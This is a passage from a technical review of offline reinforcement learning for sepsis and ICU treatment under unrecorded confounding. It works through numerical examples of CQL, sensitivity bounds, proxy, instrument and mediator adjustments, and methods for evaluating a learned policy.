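A policy that maximizes estimated survival therefore treats nobody, and 65% of patients survive, compared with 73.5% under the clinicians, a difference of 85 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. More records would narrow the margin around each estimate without correcting the error. The formula that Galesloot and colleagues use, with a 1% chance of error, gives a margin of 7 percentage points with 500 patients per group and 0.2 points with 500,000. The true rates lie outside the interval in both cases.

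### Why a lower bound can be too high

The theorems about CQL bound the recorded average, E[R | s, a], but a doctor needs a bound on the average under intervention, written E[R | s, do(a)] in the notation of da Costa Cunha and colleagues. A bound on the recorded average may not hold under intervention. Withholding treatment has a recorded value of 0.80 and a true value of 0.65, so an estimate of 0.75 would be a valid lower bound on the recorded value but 10 points above the true one.

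A larger α does not solve this for the standard version of CQL. The table shows the policy that maximizes recorded survival minus α times the departure from the clinicians' pattern:

| α | Share treated | Estimated survival, after penalty | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 48% | 73.6% | 71.0% |

As α grows, the policy approaches the recorded pattern of treating half of all patients. But it has to choose that half at random, while the clinicians chose mostly severely ill patients, who benefit more. Treating a random half gives 71.25% survival, so a policy can match the clinicians' recorded probabilities exactly and still do worse than they did. The estimate is too high for every α.

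The version of CQL that lowers every value can produce a valid bound here. With a uniform μ, an α of 0.15 would lower the value of withholding treatment from 0.80 to 0.65. But it would lower the value of treatment by the same amount, so the policy would still make the wrong choice.

Researchers who study pessimism, the general approach of using deliberately low estimates, acknowledge this limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that existing theory for such methods covered only fully observed decision processes. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes pessimism as a principle for data without hidden confounders, but adds that separate lower bounds for each state give some protection against them. That protection can change a decision if the treatment that looks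 better than it is also has the more uncertain estimate, but in the severity example both options have 500 records.

Ren and Liao claimed that shielding and importance weighting effectively suppress the palliative confounder. A later paper, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026), takes a more defensible position. It separates two problems more clearly, using pessimism to handle limited data and additional kinds of variables to adjust for confounding.

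### Two explanations for the same records

A better algorithm could not recover the truth from these records alone. Hidden differences in severity would produce the survival rates of 67% and 80%, but so would a harmful treatment if all patients were equally ill. Treating everyone would lead to 77.5% survival in the first case and 67% in the second. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of possible worlds to show that even the best treatment can differ between worlds that generate the same data.

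Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove a version for sequences of decisions. A patient earns a reward of 1 at every step spent in a good state, over *H* steps. They construct two worlds with identical records in which the same policy π has different values:

$$\left|V^{\pi}_{1}-V^{\pi}_{2}\right| = 2\varepsilon H$$

The number ε measures how strongly a hidden factor influences the clinicians. If ε is 0.1, they choose a treatment with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the factor. In both worlds, the records show that half of the patients who receive this treatment move to the good state. If everyone received it, 40% would move to the good state in one world and 60% in the other. Even this moderate influence leaves the value uncertain by a fifth of the possible total, and unlimited data would not reduce the uncertainty.

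### What happens when researchers hide a variable

Pace and colleagues tested CQL on records from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They removed variables that influence both treatment and outcome, trained policies for fluids and vasopressors without them, and then scored the policies using the complete records. Their measure of confounding, Γ, is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for patients who differ only in the hidden variable. In the severity example, Γ is 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2).

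| Hidden variables | Γ | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 13.2 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 |

CQL beat imitation by 2.8 points with the complete records, but that advantage disappeared when all 14 variables were missing. Γ is a poor predictor of how much performance drops, since CQL lost 9.6 points when the cardiovascular diagnosis was hidden and only 3.8 when age was hidden. One reason may be that Γ measures a hidden variable's effect on treatment, while the bias also depends on its effect on the outcome.

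Some of the loss isn't due to confounding, because a policy can't adapt treatment to a diagnosis it isn't given. The scores are also estimates, and other confounders may be missing even from the complete records. Pace and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a sepsis simulator, where they hid each patient's diabetes status and varied how much the simulated clinicians relied on it. They report that confounding made offline reinforcement learning's value estimates inaccurate, and that imitation seemed less prone to this bias. Their measure of uncertainty due to confounding didn't shrink with more data, but ordinary statistical uncertainty did.

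The simulator is adapted from work by Oberst and Sontag, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes. In that work, two standard evaluation methods could overestimate a policy that performed poorly when the researchers ran it. Hidden confounding and limited data both contributed to the error.

### The direction of the error

Unrecorded severity makes a treatment look worse than it is, but other hidden factors can make one look better. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the video game Pong. An expert player tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. If the recordings leave out the opponent, centre shots seem more effective than they are.

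A similar problem may arise with antibiotics for sepsis. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first dose of antibiotics. If heart failure also makes these patients more likely to die, early antibiotics will appear more beneficial than they are.

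The error also depends on what the learner is trying to do:

| Unrecorded factor | Learner that maximizes survival | Learner that imitates clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Undervalues treatment and gives too little | Treats all patients at the average rate, which is too low for severe cases |
| Turn to comfort care | Overvalues treatment, because death follows withdrawal | Copies withdrawal and gives too little to patients who could be saved |
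| Heart failure that delays treatment | Overvalues early treatment | Delays treatment for some patients without heart failure |

HCT-RL's actor network has both objectives. In a simplified version, let *m* be the clinicians' average dose in some state, *k* the estimated gain in survival per unit of dose, and *b* the weight on imitation. The best dose *d* minimizes –kd + b(d – m)², apart from a constant, which gives

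$$d = m + \frac{k}{2b}$$

In the earlier example of very high lactate, comfort care lowers the average dose to 0.28 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while the patients clinicians are still trying to save receive 0.40. If estimated survival rises linearly from 0 without the drug to 0.5 at 0.40, *k* is 1.25, which probably overstates the benefit.

With *b* at 25, the policy gives 0.31. With *b* at 2.5, the value HCT-RL uses, it gives 0.53, more than any of these patients received. With *b* at about 5.2, it gives 0.40, but only because the two errors happen to cancel, and finding that setting would require knowing which patients were in comfort care. These figures don't predict HCT-RL's actual recommendations, because it also has a conservative penalty and extra weight on active doses, but they show why a plausible dose is weak evidence that a method has removed the confounding.

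Unrecorded severity instead makes *k* too small or even negative. Sepsis records probably contain both kinds of confounding, in proportions that vary between patient states, so the direction of the combined error is hard to predict.

### Signs of confounding in sepsis data

Gottesman and colleagues found that policies trained on MIMIC-III tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die, so a rarely tried alternative can get a higher estimated value. This problem is partly due to sparse data, and CQL's penalty would reduce that part. The penalty would not help if clinicians had left many high-scoring patients untreated because those patients were in better condition than their scores suggested.

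In another experiment, the policy could only decide when to intubate a patient, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues let the policy choose fluids and vasopressors as well. They explain that the policy had identified patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. Confounding could have added to the effect if intubated patients also received other helpful treatments, because a model that omits those treatments may attribute their benefits to intubation.

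Severity can also make a poor policy look good. Supporters of learned policies have pointed out that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, they could not distinguish the three policies' mortality curves. When a policy recommends no drug, the patients who received high doses tend to be sicker, so their higher mortality doesn't show that the recommendation was right.

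A designer can also hide a recorded cause of treatment by simplifying the state. A group that mixes mild and severe cases recreates the problem in the table at the start of this section. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy from them, then repeated the process with different random starting points. Only 26% of the new treatment choices agreed with the original ones, though this instability doesn't prove that there was confounding.

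### How the bias grows over a course of treatment

A small influence on each decision can have a large effect on a whole sequence. Suppose half of all patients have a lasting hidden illness. Ill patients have a 40% chance of survival and the others have an 80% chance, whether or not they are treated. At each step, clinicians treat ill patients with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4.

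| Number of steps | Hidden illness among patients treated every time | Survival if always treated | Survival if never treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% | 75% |
| 18 | 99.9% | 40% | 80% |

After 18 steps, a useless treatment appears to halve survival. Importance weights don't correct this, because the recorded propensity at the first step is 0.5 for everyone. If the model also ignores past treatments, the propensity stays at 0.5 throughout. Namkoong and colleagues show that small amounts of confounding at every decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They also argue that in many settings, hidden factors mainly affect one decision, such as the first antibiotic, after which the team follows a standard protocol. This seems less likely for vasopressors, which clinicians adjust repeatedly at the bedside.

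Methods that work one step at a time can be less vulnerable. Kausik and colleagues prove that when an independent hidden factor arises at each step, the error of fitted Q-evaluation grows at most in proportion to εH² for small ε. But when hidden factors persist, the error can be almost as large as the full range of possible values, even if the clinicians ignored those factors.

Persistence also helps, because a lasting condition leaves traces in how a patient responds over time. Kausik and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, one can sort patients by a fixed hidden factor and estimate a policy's value correctly if their histories are long enough. Their sepsis simulation used 60 steps per patient, whereas the standard sepsis records have at most 18.

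Giving a model more history may not be enough. Pace and colleagues warn that policies based on histories remain prone to confounding, and that using histories can increase the mismatch between the recorded patients and those treated under the new policy. In Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's experiments on 12 video games, a network with memory averaged 0.09 and one without averaged 0.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. This is only weak evidence against memory, because even a network that learned by playing with the same parts of the screen hidden scored just 0.13 in the same number of steps.

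HCT-RL's encoder reads 24 hours of patient states, which might reveal a lasting condition such as heart failure. It is much less likely to detect that, within the past hour, the family and the team agreed on comfort care, because the patient's measurements may not have changed yet.

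## Can a policy be learned safely when causes are unrecorded?

Researchers deal with an unrecorded cause of treatment in two main ways. They can bound the bias by calculating the worst result that a hidden factor of limited strength could produce, or they can remove the bias by using extra variables that carry information about the hidden factor or about how the treatment works. Both strategies depend on an assumption that the records can't confirm, so someone in the hospital has to be able to defend it.

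### Limiting the strength of the hidden factor

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the marginal sensitivity model. It limits how far the true odds of treatment may differ from the odds computed from the records. Let π_b(a | s) be the probability of treatment *a* given the recorded state, and π_b(a | s, u) the probability given the hidden factor *u* as well. The model requires

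$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\bigl(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\bigr)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\bigl(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\bigr)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the severity example, clinicians treated half of all patients, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1 when the severity column is deleted. The true odds were 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so Γ must be at least 4 to cover both.

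An analyst who knows nothing about severity can still use the limit to bound the survival rate. When the recorded probability is 0.5, each patient's correct weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, which is 1.25 to 5 if Γ is 4. The 500 treated patients represent all 1,000, so their weights must add up to 1,000. In the worst case for the treatment, the 335 survivors all have the lowest weight. They then represent 419 patients, so 41.9% would survive if everyone were treated. In the best case, the 165 patients who died all have the lowest weight, and 79.4% would survive.

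| Γ | Range of weights | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 58.8% to 72.5% | 75.0% to 83.3% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 50.5% to 75.3% | 70.0% to 85.0% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 41.9% to 79.4% | 50.0% to 87.5% |
| Truth | | 77.5% | 65% |

With Γ at 1.5, the intervals don't overlap. The analyst would confidently conclude that the treatment is harmful and would be wrong, because the real confounding is stronger than a Γ of 1.5 allows. The intervals start to overlap at a Γ of 1.65, and both contain the truth at 2.75 and above. Namkoong and colleagues use the term design sensitivity for the value of Γ at which the bounds cross such a threshold.

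A hospital still needs a good rule for making decisions from wide intervals. In every row of the table, choosing the option with the better worst case would mean treating nobody, which is the wrong choice. A safer rule is to change current care only if a policy's worst case beats the 73.5% survival that clinicians achieve, which a hospital can observe directly. Above a Γ of 1.65, neither option passes, so clinicians continue to decide. This avoids the 85 extra deaths per 1,000 patients that would follow from treating nobody, but forgoes the 40 lives per 1,000 that treating everyone would save.

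The result therefore depends on who sets Γ. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make the decisions, which is sensible because doctors can say roughly how much a patient's appearance affects the treatment they choose. Another option is to hide a recorded variable and see how large Γ would have to be to account for it. Pace and colleagues measured the effect of 14 variables on treatment in intensive-care records. When their figures are converted to the scale used here, hiding any one of 13 of those variables would require a Γ above 1.65. An unrecorded factor as influential as an ordinary diagnosis could therefore overturn the conclusion in the example.

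The conversion is necessary because papers define Γ differently. In the severity example, Pace and colleagues' ratio of probabilities is also 4, but Namkoong and colleagues compare odds between two values of the hidden factor, which gives 16. A hospital that took a "reasonable" Γ from one paper and used it in another's formula could badly misjudge its margin of safety.

### When every decision is confounded

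Bounds widen quickly over a course of treatment. Suppose clinicians give a treatment half the time at each step, and information missing from the records can shift that probability only between 47.6% and 52.4%, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.1. Suppose also that 67% of patients treated at every step survived. The bounds on survival under constant treatment are then 65% and 69% for one decision, but 29% and 86% for 18 decisions if the limit applies separately at each step. The largest possible weight is 1.1 times the smallest after one step and 1.1¹⁸, or 5.6, times the smallest after 18.

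Namkoong and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the hidden factor influences only one known decision. They also improve on a simple bound that multiplies good outcomes by 1/Γ and bad ones by Γ. They require the corrected probabilities to add up to one, so making some outcomes more likely makes others less likely.

They tested the new bounds in a sepsis simulator with at most five steps, where a hidden factor influenced only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics on arrival. Immediate antibiotics were the better choice, but ordinary evaluation methods overestimated their benefit. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bound became uninformative at 1.75. In a second simulation, of language therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher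 at a Γ of 2, and the new bounds correctly showed that this ranking was uncertain.

These tests used no real patient records, and estimation became difficult beyond 10 steps. An emergency physician could judge whether later decisions follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

For treatment that continues indefinitely, Kallus and Zhou compare how often patients would be in each state in the long run under the new policy and under the clinicians, instead of multiplying weights along each patient's course. The hidden factor may be fixed from the start or redrawn at every step, but earlier treatment must not influence it. Socio-economic status might meet this condition, but a turn to comfort care does not, because families often decide on it after treatment has failed.

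The method also assumes that the process keeps returning to the same states. This assumption fits the management of a chronic illness better than a 72-hour sepsis record that ends in death or discharge. Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a two-state random walk and a nine-square grid, not on patients. The method evaluates a given policy but does not learn one. They recommend using such an analysis to inform further data collection or a randomized trial, not to replace them.

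### Learning from the worst case

Li and colleagues, whose Pong example involved a hidden opponent, do learn a policy, and they don't need a value for Γ. They assume only that rewards have known limits. With β for the behaviour policy and r_min for the lowest possible reward, their lower bound on the Q-value is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\beta(a\mid s)\Bigl(\bar r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr)+\bigl(1-\beta(a\mid s)\bigr)\Bigl(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr)$$

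The first part is an ordinary Bellman backup for patients who received treatment *a*, with r̄ as their average immediate reward. The second part covers patients who received a different treatment. How they would have responded to *a* can't be known from the records, so the formula assumes the lowest reward and the worst next state. The algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a deep Q-network on this formula, so each record updates the value of the treatment given and also pulls the value of every other treatment towards its worst case.

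Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the 12 video games, on a scale where the expert scores 1, while standard Q-networks scored about 0.1. Causal-DQN beat the expert in seven of the games. In Pong, it learned to follow the ball and place its shots in the corners.

This is a large improvement, but the games favoured the method. Li and colleagues masked the features that the expert attended to, and in Pong neither the score nor the opponent's position is necessary for winning, so a cautious strategy that ignored them could do very well. The hidden severity of a patient's illness usually matters much more. The learner could also request new recordings from the expert throughout training, which is impossible with a fixed set of hospital records.

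In the severity example, the bound is 0.5 × 67% = 33.5% for treating everyone and 0.5 × 80% = 40% for treating nobody, so a policy that maximized the bound would again treat nobody. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, a treatment's bound can't exceed the share of patients who received it. The high dose that 4 in 1,000 patients received would therefore score at most 0.4%, even if the dataset had a million records and every one of those patients survived.

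The bound also becomes more pessimistic with each step. If the worst possible state means near-certain death, and clinicians give the best treatment 90% of the time, the lower bound on survival after 18 steps is at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, even if every recorded patient survives. A clinician can easily defend the assumption about rewards, since survival has an obvious best and worst value. But the formula also assumes a new hidden factor at each step, which a lasting, unrecorded illness would violate.

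*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the idea to continuous actions. In its example, the data come from a simulated hopping robot whose controller could observe every joint, but the learner can't observe the thigh angle. The method uses the bounds to give the learner extra rewards as it practises. This may speed up training for a robot, but it still requires trial and error, which can't be done on patients.

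### Penalizing disagreement between explanations

The worst case may be an explanation that nobody finds plausible. Pace and colleagues instead build several explanations that fit the records and measure how much those explanations differ. They call this variation delphic uncertainty, which is unrelated to the *Delphi* sepsis system.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several models of the records, each with its own invented hidden factor and its own assumptions about how that factor is distributed.
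2. In each model, estimate how the hidden factor influenced the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes.
3. Use each model to calculate the Q-values of the policy under training.
4. Subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of these values from the target that conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses.

With *w* numbering the models and λ setting the strength of the penalty, the new target is

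$$y'(s,a)=y(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl(Q_w(s,a)\bigr)$$

In the severity example, one model might assume that all patients were equally ill, which gives 67% survival if everyone is treated and 80% if nobody is. Another might match the true pattern of severity, which gives 77.5% and 65%. The variance across the two models is 0.0028 for treatment and 0.0056 for no treatment, so the penalty is larger for withholding treatment. Once λ exceeds about 45, the policy correctly treats everyone. But the records give no reason to set λ that high or to consider only these two models.

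Pace and colleagues added this penalty to CQL in their test on real intensive-care records with deliberately hidden variables, where the reward was for avoiding circulatory failure:

| Hidden variables | Γ (ratio of probabilities) | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 13.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
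| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty improved on CQL in every test with a Γ above 10. When nothing was hidden, it lowered the score by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The method has also come closer to a clinical test than the other bounding methods here. Six clinicians compared recommended actions in simulated patient courses without knowing which policy had produced them, and Pace and colleagues report that their rankings supported the method.

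The main weakness is that the models may agree, and so keep the penalty small, even when the bias is large. Pace and colleagues train models for only a few of the possible explanations, and networks trained on the same records may settle on similar ones. Each model also assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout a patient's stay, which is reasonable for a chronic disease but wrong for a decision to begin comfort care.

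Clinicians could check whether the penalty is highest where they know they rely on unrecorded information. In the sepsis simulator, it was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect was confounded by the hidden diabetes status. But clinicians could not say what λ should be or whether the models are varied enough, so the team that built the system would have to justify these choices with tests that deliberately hide variables.

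### Three kinds of extra information

Removing the bias requires variables with a particular causal relation to the treatment, the outcome and the hidden factor. The hypothetical examples below use the survival rates from the severity example.

**Proxies** are recorded traces of the hidden factor. Suppose nurses note before treatment whether a patient is drowsy and whether they requested an unscheduled check. Each sign is present in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for drowsiness alone reduces the apparent harm of treatment from 13 points to about 6. The rest remains because drowsiness is an imperfect sign of severity.

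Using both signs can remove it. The method looks for a score for drowsy patients, *x*, and one for alert patients, *y*, whose average matches the survival rate whether or not nurses requested a check. Among treated patients with an extra check, 76.5% are drowsy and 62.1% survive. Among those without one, 50% are drowsy and 77.5% survive. So

$$0.765\,x+0.235\,y=0.621,\qquad 0.5\,x+0.5\,y=0.775$$

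The solution is about 0.48 for *x* and 1.07 for *y*. The scores can exceed 1 because they are not probabilities. Half of the 1,000 patients are drowsy, so the average score is 0.775, which is the true survival rate if everyone were treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.65. Researchers call such a scoring rule a bridge function, and finding it did not require knowing who was severely ill.

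The calculation fails if doctors decided on treatment partly because of the drowsiness itself, or if the extra check saved lives. Bedside nurses and doctors can best judge both conditions. The proxies also need to distinguish every relevant level of the hidden factor, which statisticians call completeness. For example, a yes-or-no sign cannot separate three levels of severity. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy-based method, PACE, achieved a 65% higher reward under confounding, but they tested it on simple artificial tasks.

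**Instruments** influence the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. The duty roster could be one. Suppose patients arrive at random during the shifts of two groups of doctors. The first group treats 30% of mild and 90% of severe cases, and the second treats 10% and 70%. Survival is 74.75% among the first group's patients and 72.25% among the second's. The first group treats 20 percentage points more of its patients, and their survival is 2.5 points higher, so the estimated effect of treatment is 2.5 / 20, or 12.5 points, which is correct.

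This estimate applies to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor is on duty. Here, half of these patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, as in the whole group. If the doctors differed only in how they treated severe cases, the estimate would be 20 points and would not apply to mild cases.

The head of the unit could say whether patients are assigned without regard to severity, and whether the doctors who treat more also differ in other ways, such as giving antibiotics sooner. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error around the 12.5 points is about 27 points either way, and reducing it to 5 would take about 30,000 patients.

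**Mediators** lie on the path between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors mark some antibiotic orders as urgent, mostly for severe cases. The first dose arrives within an hour for 80% of urgent orders and 40% of routine ones, depending on how busy the pharmacy is. Only prompt arrival affects survival:

| Order | Survival if the dose is prompt | Survival if it is late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
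| Urgent | 67% | 50% | 63.6% |
| Routine | 88% | 80% | 83.2% |

Survival is higher with a prompt dose in each row, even though urgent orders look harmful. Half the orders are urgent, so average survival is 77.5% with a prompt dose and 65% with a late one. If every order were urgent, 80% of doses would be prompt and 75% of patients would survive, compared with 70% of patients if every order were routine. This calculation is called front-door adjustment.

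Using the delay before a drug is given as a mediator fails if nurses hurry to fetch the drug for the sickest patients, because the hidden severity then affects the delay directly. It also fails if an urgent order brings other help, such as a senior doctor. Pharmacists and nurses could judge whether either happens, and timestamps could provide some evidence. Blood pressure would be a poor mediator for vasopressors, since severity affects how a patient's blood pressure responds, and the drug can harm the heart in ways that don't depend on blood pressure.

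All three corrections still need enough records of each combination. Liao and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues combined mediators with pessimistic offline reinforcement learning in 2024. Pessimism addresses only limited data, so it will not correct the estimate if the mediator is invalid.

### Combining hospitals

One hospital rarely has all the necessary variables. Liao and colleagues propose combining several sources, for example one hospital with a usable instrument and another with good proxies, to learn a policy for a third. Their method uses a causal diagram to determine which relationships are the same across hospitals. It then estimates bridge functions from the relevant sources, calculates a range of plausible values for each result, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within those ranges.

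For single decisions with simple linear models, they prove that the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where *N* is the number of records, so four times as much data halves the loss. The extra variables make this possible by removing the bias. With bounds alone, a gap remains however much data a hospital collects. For sequences of decisions, their algorithm also assumes that patients' states change according to a linear model with normally distributed noise, which greatly simplifies septic shock.

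The listed contributions include numerical experiments but no test on patient records. To justify the assumptions, clinicians from every participating hospital would have to agree, for instance, that a vasopressor has the same effect on similar patients at each hospital, even if the hospitals have different customs for starting it. The method is cautious about uncertainty from limited data but does not account for the possibility that the causal diagram is wrong.

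### Causes known in training but not at the bedside

Sometimes past records contain the cause of a treatment, but the policy can't use it. A laboratory result may arrive too late, or a hospital may forbid the use of a sensitive variable. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, call such variables runtime confounders. Developers often delete these variables from the training data to match what the policy will have available in use, but deleting them creates a hidden confounder.

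The solution is to restrict the policy but not the correction. With *x* for the variables available at the bedside and *u* for the others, the importance weight at each step is

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}$$

In the severity example, suppose the old records include severity but it is not available at the bedside. These weights still give the correct estimate of 77.5% for treating everyone, but if a developer deletes severity first, the estimate is 67%.

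In the earlier example of two patients with the same blood pressure, removing the treatment history lowered survival from 67.5% to 57.5%. But a policy that can't tell the two groups apart could still reach 65% by giving everyone a high dose. So lacking the history at the bedside accounts for only 2.5 points of the loss, and deleting it during training accounts for the other 7.5. This supports the earlier suggestion to hide past doses only from the network that proposes doses.

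Kim and colleagues prove that their policy's shortfall approaches the unavoidable part as data grow. They also provide a test of whether a missing variable is worth collecting. The test learns the policy twice on one half of the records, once with the variable and once without it, and compares the two versions on the other half. However, the theorem's error term can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and their main experiments had only five decisions.

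In artificial data, policies trained without the missing variables got worse as confounding increased, and their confidence intervals often missed the true value. The corrected method stayed close to a policy that had all the information. In an Alzheimer's disease simulator, the correction made little difference, but giving the policy the disease subtype at the time of treatment raised its value by about 6 points. Five other variables, including a standard memory test, added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues did not test the method on real patient records.

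A hospital can easily establish which variables arrive too late. The method also requires the old records to contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is harder to justify. It therefore helps when information is recorded but arrives too late, but not when a judgement was never written down.

The method is poorly suited to comfort care, although it seems a natural application because staff may chart the decision hours after making it. The method also requires that every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of receiving every treatment. Clinicians almost never start aggressive life support for patients in comfort care, so these patients' records can't provide the missing comparison. It would be simpler to remove their records from the moment of the decision onward, and to let the bedside team switch off the policy when they know that the goal of care has changed.

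## How can a learned policy be checked before it reaches patients?

Old records can only partly show whether patients would do better if clinicians followed a learned policy. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence in six steps: describing the clinical decision faithfully, showing that the records can support a comparison, estimating the policy's value, trying to make the policy fail, testing it prospectively, and monitoring it in use. Most published studies stop at the third step. Zhao regards a good score there as an early result. It can help rule out poorly supported policies before a trial, but it doesn't show that care would improve.

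### Four ways to score a policy

The easiest score to obtain is the Q-value the program learned during training, but it is also the least reliable, because the program chose its treatments for their high estimates. In the earlier example of three doses, plain Q-learning estimates 100% survival for a high dose that saves only half of patients.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) keeps the policy π fixed and fits a new Q-function to it:

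$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning uses the highest-scoring treatment at the next step. FQE averages over the treatments the policy would give, so it doesn't select new overestimates. It can still repeat an old one, so separate test data matter as much as the formula. On the same 1,000 records, FQE also estimates 100% survival with the high dose. On 1,000 new records, its estimate would be 50% on average, but with four new high-dose patients there is still a 1 in 16 chance that all of them survive and the estimate is again 100%.

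In 2021, Tang and Wiens compared such scores with the true ranking of policies. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports that the rank correlation was 0.89 for FQE and below 0.3 for the learner's own Q-values. A correlation of 0.89 means that FQE put the policies in nearly the right order, but it could still have overestimated the value of every policy.

Importance sampling, the third method, needs no Q-function, but few patients may match the policy. The fourth method, the doubly robust estimate, starts from a Q-function and uses importance weights to correct its errors. With ρ for the ratio between the policy's probability of the recorded treatment and the clinicians', it works backwards from the last decision:

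$$\hat V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

For a single decision, the estimate is right if either the Q-function or the propensities are right. The earlier example of 1,000 mildly and severely ill patients shows this. Treating everyone would give 77.5% survival, and each method estimates that figure as follows:

| Where severity is used | Q-function | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
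|---|---|---|---|
| In both models | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Only in the propensities | 67% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Only in the Q-function | 77.5% | 67% | 77.5% |
| Nowhere, because nobody recorded it | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, all three methods give the same wrong estimate. The doubly robust method needs only one of its two models to account for severity correctly, but a hidden confounder biases both. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic that doesn't remove the need to justify their shared assumptions. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one estimate is wrong.

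Estimates of a policy's value often disagree. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared imitation, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and a third offline method. All three policies gave more vasopressor at low blood pressure, as a clinician would expect. But the estimates from weighted importance sampling and FQE varied substantially, and the methods' confidence intervals overlapped, so it was not possible to tell from the records which policy was best.

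### The designer's choices change the score

Luo and colleagues point out that sepsis studies also differ in which of these methods they use, and that many leave out simple baselines such as a random policy or plain imitation. Their more than 17,000 evaluations show why these baselines are useful. When a random policy outscores a learned one, the most likely explanation is that the evaluation doesn't distinguish good treatment from bad, and researchers who leave out the random policy would miss this problem.

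A learned policy's estimated mortality also depends on the reward used to train it. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* gives doubly robust scores and estimated mortality for seven reward designs. It puts mortality at 14.5% for the clinicians and between 11.3% and 17.2% for the learned policies. One reward produced the worst policy (17.2%) and another a policy close to the clinicians' (14.7%), yet combining the two produced the best (11.3%). The margins of about half a percentage point around each figure don't include the variation between rewards. A researcher who tried several rewards and reported only the best result would claim a 3-point fall in mortality.

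Zhao recommends making the policy's sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, there is a problem with the study's definition of success, and its results don't establish which policy is best.

### An improvement that disappeared

Rhee's study shows how a policy can pass several checks for the wrong reason. It used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 large hospitals, and its main analysis covers 44,894 patients treated after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

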